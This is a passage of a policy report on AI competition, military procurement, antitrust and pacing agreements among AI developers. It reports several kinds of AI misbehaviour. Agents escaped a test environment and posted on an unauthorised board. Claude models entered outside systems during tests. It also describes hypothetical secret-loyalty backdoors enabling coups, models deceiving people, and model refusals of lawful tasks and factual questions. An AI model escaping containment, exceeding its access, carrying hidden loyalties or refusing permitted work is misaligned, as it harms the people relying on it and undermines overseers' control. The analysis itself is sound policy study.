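| Decision | Against the Pentagon (August 2026) | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

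The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but ruled that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a lawful task. Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favors the Pentagon.

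Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The appeals court's decision let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. It didn't overturn Lin's ruling, and other federal agencies could still buy Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

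### When can a supplier say no?

The military had reason to accept Anthropic's limits only if replacing Claude would cost more than the forbidden uses were worth. Suppose the best model is worth 100 a year to an army, and the uses its supplier forbids would be worth another 5. A rival's model is worth 98, has no such limits, and costs 1 a year to switch to. The army gets 98 + 5 − 1 = 102 if it switches and 100 if it stays, so it switches.

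The supplier could keep its limits in two cases. If the rival's model were worth only 90, switching would bring 94, and the army would accept the conditions. If the rival insisted on the same limits, switching would bring 97, and the army would gain nothing by leaving. These numbers are invented, but the leading models are close in ability, and Anthropic's rivals were willing to sell on broader terms.

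Replacing a supplier takes time, which gives the supplier some temporary leverage. In September, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems.

A company that receives the supply chain label for refusing the government's terms loses sales to contractors as well as its own contract. This gives other suppliers more reason to accept the terms, which makes any company that refuses easier to replace. Public opinion can push the other way, as it did when OpenAI changed its contract.

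Open-weight models weaken suppliers further. A military that runs one on its own computers doesn't need the developer's cooperation. The licence might forbid some uses, but the developer would probably never find out about a violation on a classified network.

### Who should set the limits?

Many people would say that a company shouldn't have the power to decide which lawful orders its products will carry out. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. A commander also has to know before an operation whether the software will work. And a future supplier could use the same power for worse reasons, for example to stop the military from defending an ally in which the supplier's owner has no interest.

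This argument is strong where the law is clear and enforced, but weaker for new technology. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could read and combine millions of people's records cheaply, so a use can be lawful simply because nobody has thought to forbid it. The government also interprets the law for itself in secret operations, and citizens may not learn of an abuse for years. A supplier that refuses can't stop the government from buying elsewhere, but it can make the disagreement public.

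The kind of limit a company sets also matters. If a company declines to sell a product for a certain purpose, the government can choose a different one. But changing the product after the military has come to depend on it could endanger soldiers, which was the appeals court's main worry. A contract could address this risk by setting the limits in advance and forbidding the supplier from changing them without notice.

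Congress could also write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. These legal limits would have the democratic authority that Anthropic's own limits lacked. They would also apply no matter which company supplied the model, so no single company would have to risk losing business to a rival by defending them.

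## Would fewer developers be safer?

If Anthropic had been the only developer, the US government would have had to accept the company's limits on military use or take it over. But a sole developer wouldn't have to hurry to stay ahead of anyone.

Having fewer developers would probably reduce racing and make supervision easier, but it would give more power to the people in charge of the remaining ones. A rule that slowed several developers at once could provide much of the same safety without concentrating power in this way. The case for a single developer is therefore strongest if no such rule is possible.

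### The case for having few

The formula in Gan's model implies that a lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule. Real developers have foreign rivals, so a more practical argument is that pooling resources would create a lead large enough to give them time for safety work.

If the United States merged three equally large companies, the merged project would have three times the computing power of each. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so tripling it would make research about 1.7 times as fast. The project could then do a year's work in about seven months and spend the other five on safety without losing ground to China.

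*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, gives several reasons why a single project might not be safer. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the critical moment.

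Fewer developers would be easier to supervise. A regulator with 60 inspectors could place 20 in each of three companies, but only six in each of ten. Thieves would also have fewer systems to attack, and a single project could spend more on protecting its systems. But that project would be a more valuable target, so foreign states would try harder to break in. Forethought can't tell which effect would be stronger.

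### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer could also drop out voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

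It is doubtful whether the promise still stands. Altman (2026) set out how OpenAI now works in *Our principles* without repeating the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The closest Altman came was to predict periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is much less than helping a rival win. But he didn't withdraw the promise, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

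Even if OpenAI still accepts the promise, it would be hard to apply. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The charter also seems to assume that one project would be clearly ahead, but several companies are now within months of each other. If Anthropic and Google both qualified, OpenAI would have to choose which one to help, and its help might intensify the race between them.

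### One project for several countries

A national project, such as the Manhattan-style program that a congressional commission recommended in 2024, would put the most advanced AI under one government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes sharing control among democracies. It takes Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, as its model:

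- The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project. They would ban training of frontier models outside it and hire one or more existing companies to do the work.
- The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for everyday decisions. Releasing a model's weights or changing its basic goals would take a two-thirds majority and the consent of six of the nine founders.
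- Half of the data centers would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, in case the American government tried to seize the project.
- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.
- Other countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access and a share of the profits. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade.

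A multinational project would make it harder for one president to misuse the technology than a purely American one would. But more countries would mean more bureaucracy and more places for spies to get in. The technical safeguards are also uncertain. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than one in use.

China could join later but wouldn't be a founder, so the race between the two countries might continue. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to set up and easier for a member of the Security Council to block.

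Forethought's 2026 note tentatively favors an international project, while its 2024 note tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. The 2024 note also raises a problem for the 2026 one. A company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, but a monopoly keeps its internal checks only as long as the people in charge choose to keep them or someone else can force them to.

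### Could someone use AI to seize power?

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many people to cooperate, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

A political or military leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Having several rival developers would do little to prevent this, because the leader needs only one willing supplier. Competition might even make it easier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Laws about whom military AI must obey would be a better defence.

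The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into its systems. A military robot with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army had deployed it. Rival developers have the expertise to notice suspicious behaviour and a commercial reason to publicise it. But they can't inspect the weights of a closed model, and a hidden loyalty might become apparent only when it was too late.

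Having several suppliers would limit the damage, though. If three independent companies each supplied a third of an army's drones, one disloyal model would control only a third of them. For this reason, Davidson and his coauthors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one company.

Finally, a small group inside a company or government could keep an extremely capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, hack opponents and plan a takeover. Rivals are the most useful protection against this, because their models could help others defend themselves. This works only while the rivals stay close behind. A three-month lead is probably too short to take over a country now, but it might be enough if AI greatly sped up its own development. Rivals also wouldn't help if the government controlled them all.

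Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so these arguments are about what AI would make possible, not how often such coups would happen.

### Do rival models fail together?

Having several developers also gives people a choice in less dramatic situations. Users who distrust one company can go to another, as many did after OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon. Researchers who object to their employer's safety practices can work for a competitor. If there were only one project, quitting it would mean leaving frontier research. Rivals can also find and publicise each other's faults.

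A single design flaw also seems likely to do less damage when there are several models. If every bank used the same model to detect fraud, a criminal who learned to fool it could rob them all. Three models would offer better protection, but only if they had different weaknesses.

In practice, models from different developers share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

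Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so the models' shared errors explain only part of the difference.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern when older GPT, Claude and Gemini models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall in step. Averaging three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by two thirds if their errors were independent, but by only about 15% with a correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone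 makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

Different models make some of the same errors when they write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models in which combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such comparisons depend on how much agreement one should expect. Suppose two models both get the 50 easy questions on a test right and the 50 hard ones wrong. Their results match on every question, while those of two models with independent 50% success rates would match only half the time. The models needn't share a flaw to agree this often, because the questions differ in difficulty.

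If both models fail at the same task, neither can back up the other, whatever the reason, but the reason does affect the remedy. A different kind of model may help if the first two learned the same mistake, but not if the task is too hard for all of them.

Some combinations of models share fewer failures than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar 38 models' ordinary writing was by compressing pairs of texts together, because texts with common patterns compress better. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten sets of tests. Shared failures beyond chance were 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicts, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether using such pairs makes a whole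 system more reliable.

These studies are all about wrong answers, so they can't show whether different companies' models would escape human control under the same conditions. OpenAI said in its reply to California's lawsuit that every major lab has identified the same problem, which gives some reason to think the models might.

### Is the market concentrating anyway?

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn that the market could "tip" toward one company whose early advantage keeps growing. Training a model costs much more than offering it to another customer. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs $100 from each to cover it, while one with 10 million customers needs $1,000. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as the cloud computers and the models that run on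 them.

In October 2024, at least 14 companies had models at or near the frontier, according to a summary of the paper by the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). Three American companies now lead the field, although leading is a stricter standard than being at or near the frontier.

The revenue figures for 2026 don't suggest that the market has tipped toward one company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later. OpenAI's had been $25 billion in February. OpenAI's revenue chief accused Anthropic of overstating its figure by about $8 billion, which would put it at $22 billion, slightly behind OpenAI. Either way, Anthropic, a much smaller company, had caught up despite OpenAI's head start and roughly a billion users. Mint's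 *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* reports that by August OpenAI was offering discounts to win business customers back.

Newcomers would find it much harder to compete. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in early 2026, and both it and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year. Counting the leading developers also overstates how independent they are. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon and Google, which compete with it, and most American developers need Nvidia's chips.

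Competition authorities generally want to keep AI markets open. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, points out that forecasts of AI's economic benefits assume broad access to affordable tools, and that this access depends largely on whether new companies can enter the market and customers can switch cheaply.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers. Two months later, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. That September, the court hearing the US Justice Department's case against Google over internet search barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app.

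Competition authorities look mainly at prices, choice and innovation, so a merger that made AI safer could still break the law. Agreements to slow down AI development could break it too. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers are already suing developers over an alleged agreement of this kind.

### Four ways to organise AI development

| | Risk of accidents | Abuse of power | Access |
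|---|---|---|---|
| One private leader | Low if it uses its lead to be careful, but nothing forces it to | Highest, because few outsiders could detect or resist it | Narrow, on the leader's terms |
| A few private firms | Higher because they race, but regulators can watch them all | Lower while they stay close and independent | Broad, though each firm can cut customers off |
| A public project beside private firms | Lower if the project puts safety first and the firms respond | Private rivals limit the government's power, unless it controls them too | Broad, and the project could serve people whom firms neglect |
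| Many open developers | Hardest to control, because nobody can stop every copy | Hard for one group to dominate, but easy for many to misuse AI | Broadest, for those who have enough chips |

The judgments about access are the best supported, since prices have fallen and dissatisfied customers have switched suppliers. The judgments about accidents depend much more on assumptions. An extra developer makes the others more reckless in some race models but not in others, and the experiments aren't enough to tell which models are right. There is also little evidence on whether a leader would use its advantage to slow down. OpenAI led by about a year after releasing GPT-4, but we can't tell from one case what a company would do with a similar lead in developing much more powerful AI.

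The UChicago Harris account also assumes that the public project would put safety first. A government determined to beat China could instead run its project as one more competitor, while regulating the firms it was competing with.

The judgments about abuse of power come mainly from reasoning about what AI could do and from experience with other kinds of monopoly and government. They still matter when governments decide what to do first. A government that starts with several developers can merge them later if it can't make them slow down, but it may be unable to break up a single project whose AI has given its owners overwhelming power. Waiting to merge them is also dangerous, because a race could cause a catastrophe first.

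## Can competitors agree on limits, and would they keep them?

Developers could slow down without merging if they agreed on a limit and each kept to it. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI companies backed a slower pace, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord with the White House. The accord covers safety controls and audits but not the pace of development.

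Competition law generally lets rivals share safety findings but may forbid them from agreeing to delay products, so a limit on how fast they develop AI probably needs government backing. A law would also be harder to break than a promise. But President Trump doesn't want the industry to slow down, and critics suspect the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from newcomers.

### The calls to slow down

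In the attack on Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. That summer, Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

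Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

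- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so they can check its safety practices and training methods. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

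Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the call, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. In July, he had said that companies might have to slow down, but in a way that didn't feel like "regulatory capture" or "collusion", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

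Companies that support a slower pace may still struggle to agree on one, because they first have to decide what to limit. They could cap the computing power used for training, although more efficient methods would gradually weaken the cap. They could restrict the use of AI to improve AI, but they would have to distinguish that from ordinary programming help. Or they could set checkpoints. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to pass specified safety tests before the company developed it further. Checkpoints are the limits most directly tied to the danger, but they depend on tests that have often given ambiguous results.

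Trump refused to slow the industry down and dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Chinese state media objected to the second step because it excluded China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, and he expects this kind of pressure to pull companies away from it.

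### What the companies signed

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Administration officials and the companies set dates for them on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

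| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31 |
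| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31 to review compliance |

The accord has no penalties, and the labs in Gan's model would keep racing without a speed limit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would meet the December deadline.

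Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves open turning the controls into law later. Trump has also set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

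The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, might be able to act against a company that broke its word. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used that ban against companies that break their own privacy promises. The FTC would have a fairly simple case if a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", the word used in the accord, or that customers had relied on the promise.

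### Sharing findings and delaying products

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", so a court won't ask whether they did any good. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

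Suppose three companies each planned to release a better model in January, but agree to wait until July. Their customers have to use older models for six months, and none of the companies risks losing them to the others. A court might see this as a restriction of output, whatever the companies' motives.

A safety motive may not protect a pact even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent the authorities from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, a lower risk of catastrophe might not count in a pact's favor.

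Sharing a safety finding is different because each company still decides for itself what to do. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a trick that gets past safeguards, both can fix their models and go on competing. The risk grows as an agreement takes more decisions out of the companies' hands:

| Agreement between rivals | Probable treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about security flaws | Usually lawful |
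| Pay for safety research together, but set their own release dates | Rule of reason, with a good chance of approval |
| Require the same safety tests before release | Rule of reason, with more risk if the tests keep newcomers out |
| Delay all stronger models by six months | Possibly illegal per se |

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and each company has to decide its conduct independently. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful if they don't make it harder for competitors to enter the market or grow. The treaty also allows some restrictive agreements if consumers share the benefits, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A pact to slow AI development would have to meet all these conditions.

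Even exchanging information can break EU law if it tells companies what their rivals are about to do. This is a problem for pacing, since companies are more likely to hold back when they can see their rivals doing the same. An outside evaluator could report only whether each company had kept to the limit. That would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because an exchange through a third party can also break the law, as European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains.

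A legal requirement to disclose the information also helps. In a case about Portuguese banks, the EU's top court said that exchanging information as the law requires doesn't break Article 101, provided the exchange affects the market no more than compliance would. A government could therefore require developers to publish certain safety results, but that duty wouldn't justify exchanging launch plans as well.

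### Do they need an exemption?

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

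OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Several antitrust experts agreed, pointing to an earlier statement in which the US authorities approved the sharing of cybersecurity information. But that statement doesn't cover a joint delay, which carries the greatest legal risk.

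The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, partly because industries have used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance from the authorities. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to challenge their plan.

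Such a letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, and American law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google within days of Amodei's essay. They claim that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, and that the coordination began with the July open letter from AI company staff. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, Stan reports, so the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just express the same opinion. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it privately.

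The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts judge such projects by the rule of reason, and companies that register them can limit any damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements on the pace of development. A company could use the Act to study safety with a rival, but could hardly rely on it when agreeing with that rival to postpone a product.

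US authorities have been sceptical of cooperation between competitors but have not ruled it out. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still act against unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that another senior official wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them.

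The government could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement with its rivals, and wouldn't need an exemption to comply.

### What rivals already do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety research and standards. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum doesn't decide when its members may release a model, which lowers its risk of breaking competition law but also means it can't slow them down.

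In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes agreed with the user too readily. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at putting the developer's rules ahead of a user's, but easier than o3 to trick into breaking their safeguards. In one test of factual questions, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

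The exchange shows that close rivals can find and publish faults in each other's models. Each company had a reason to look hard, and neither paid the other for a good report. But the tests covered only models already on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face a year later included one OpenAI had never released, so tests of this kind wouldn't have caught it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also worked together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Semafor. This is poor evidence that they could slow down together, because preventing copying protects their sales, while slowing down would put those sales at risk.

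### Safety rule or barrier to newcomers?

Many critics see calls for restraint as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, while large ones could afford it.

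A speed limit could also protect the lead of whichever company is ahead when the limit starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If every company slowed down equally, rivals who hoped to overtake the leader would lose that chance, or at least have to wait longer.

But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for a rule that binds everyone, and its rivals are unlikely to accept one that puts them further behind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote when he signed the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). The letter was probably not meant to protect the leader, since its signatories worked for several competing companies, including some that were behind, and Meta's chief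 AI scientist supported it.

Motives are hard to prove, but anyone can read the proposed rule. Four features help to show whom it serves.

**Who has to comply.** If safety tests cost $20 million per model, testing one model takes 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. A law can exempt small companies by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as Anthropic proposed in June 2026 (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). But a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time. If companies' computing power triples every year, one with a ninth as much as the leaders will reach today's frontier level in two years. Raising the threshold would keep that company exempt, but it would also exempt models at today's frontier level, and any that are dangerous now will still be dangerous then.

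**Who writes the tests.** Under the accord, the signatories develop the standards together, so they could choose tests that suit their own products. For example, if every developer had to be able to withdraw a faulty model, nobody could publish a model's weights. Such a rule has a real safety reason, but it would also remove Anthropic's and OpenAI's cheapest competitors. An independent body could better decide whether the safety benefit justified losing them.

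A rule should bind the companies that propose it. Anthropic would give up real freedom under its June proposal, which would let the government block its models if outside tests found unacceptable risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that worsens these dangers. A limit on speed should also make its sponsors go slower than they had planned. A limit that let companies triple their training compute in a year would not slow a sponsor that expected only to double it.

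A weak federal law could help the companies by overriding tougher state laws. Amodei opposes broad preemption of this kind, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His opposition counts against the charge of regulatory capture.

### Pledges, audits and laws

The companies can promise to hold back, let auditors check their promises, or support a law that makes restraint compulsory:

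| | Voluntary pledge | Audited commitment | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Companies that choose to sign | Companies that sign and let auditors in | Every developer covered by the law, willing or not |
| What can outsiders check? | Public models and whatever the company publishes | Internal work, as far as the company gives access | Whatever the law lets inspectors demand |
| What does a defector lose? | Its reputation, and possibly a deception case | The same, but discovery is more likely | Money, or permission to train or release models |

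A company can let a pledge lapse without penalty. AI companies have often given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, but Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. Mondaq describes this as a first for a major model. The institute had no power to require testing, whatever Anthropic's reason for not submitting the model.

An evaluator inside the company could notice much more, including an unannounced training run. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank. An AI company could ignore an evaluator or end the arrangement, although either might look bad in public.

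The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators, according to The American Conservative. Payment by the company being evaluated can encourage leniency, as credit-rating agencies show. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that METR has been lenient. A public body could avoid the conflict by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers.

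Audits and laws work best together. Suppose a company could gain $2 billion by secretly breaking a speed limit. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine would have to be more than $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If evaluators inside the company raised that chance to four in five, a fine of just over $2.5 billion would be enough. Without a fine, even a company that was certain to be caught would be deterred only by the damage to its reputation and the prospect that its rivals would speed up too.

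In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and include wider measures to control the pace of frontier development. Because legislation is slow, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. The accord's first deadlines will test how seriously they take that work. An American law could limit the speed of AI development at home, but it wouldn't bind developers in China, and talks between Washington and Beijing haven't yet produced such a limit.
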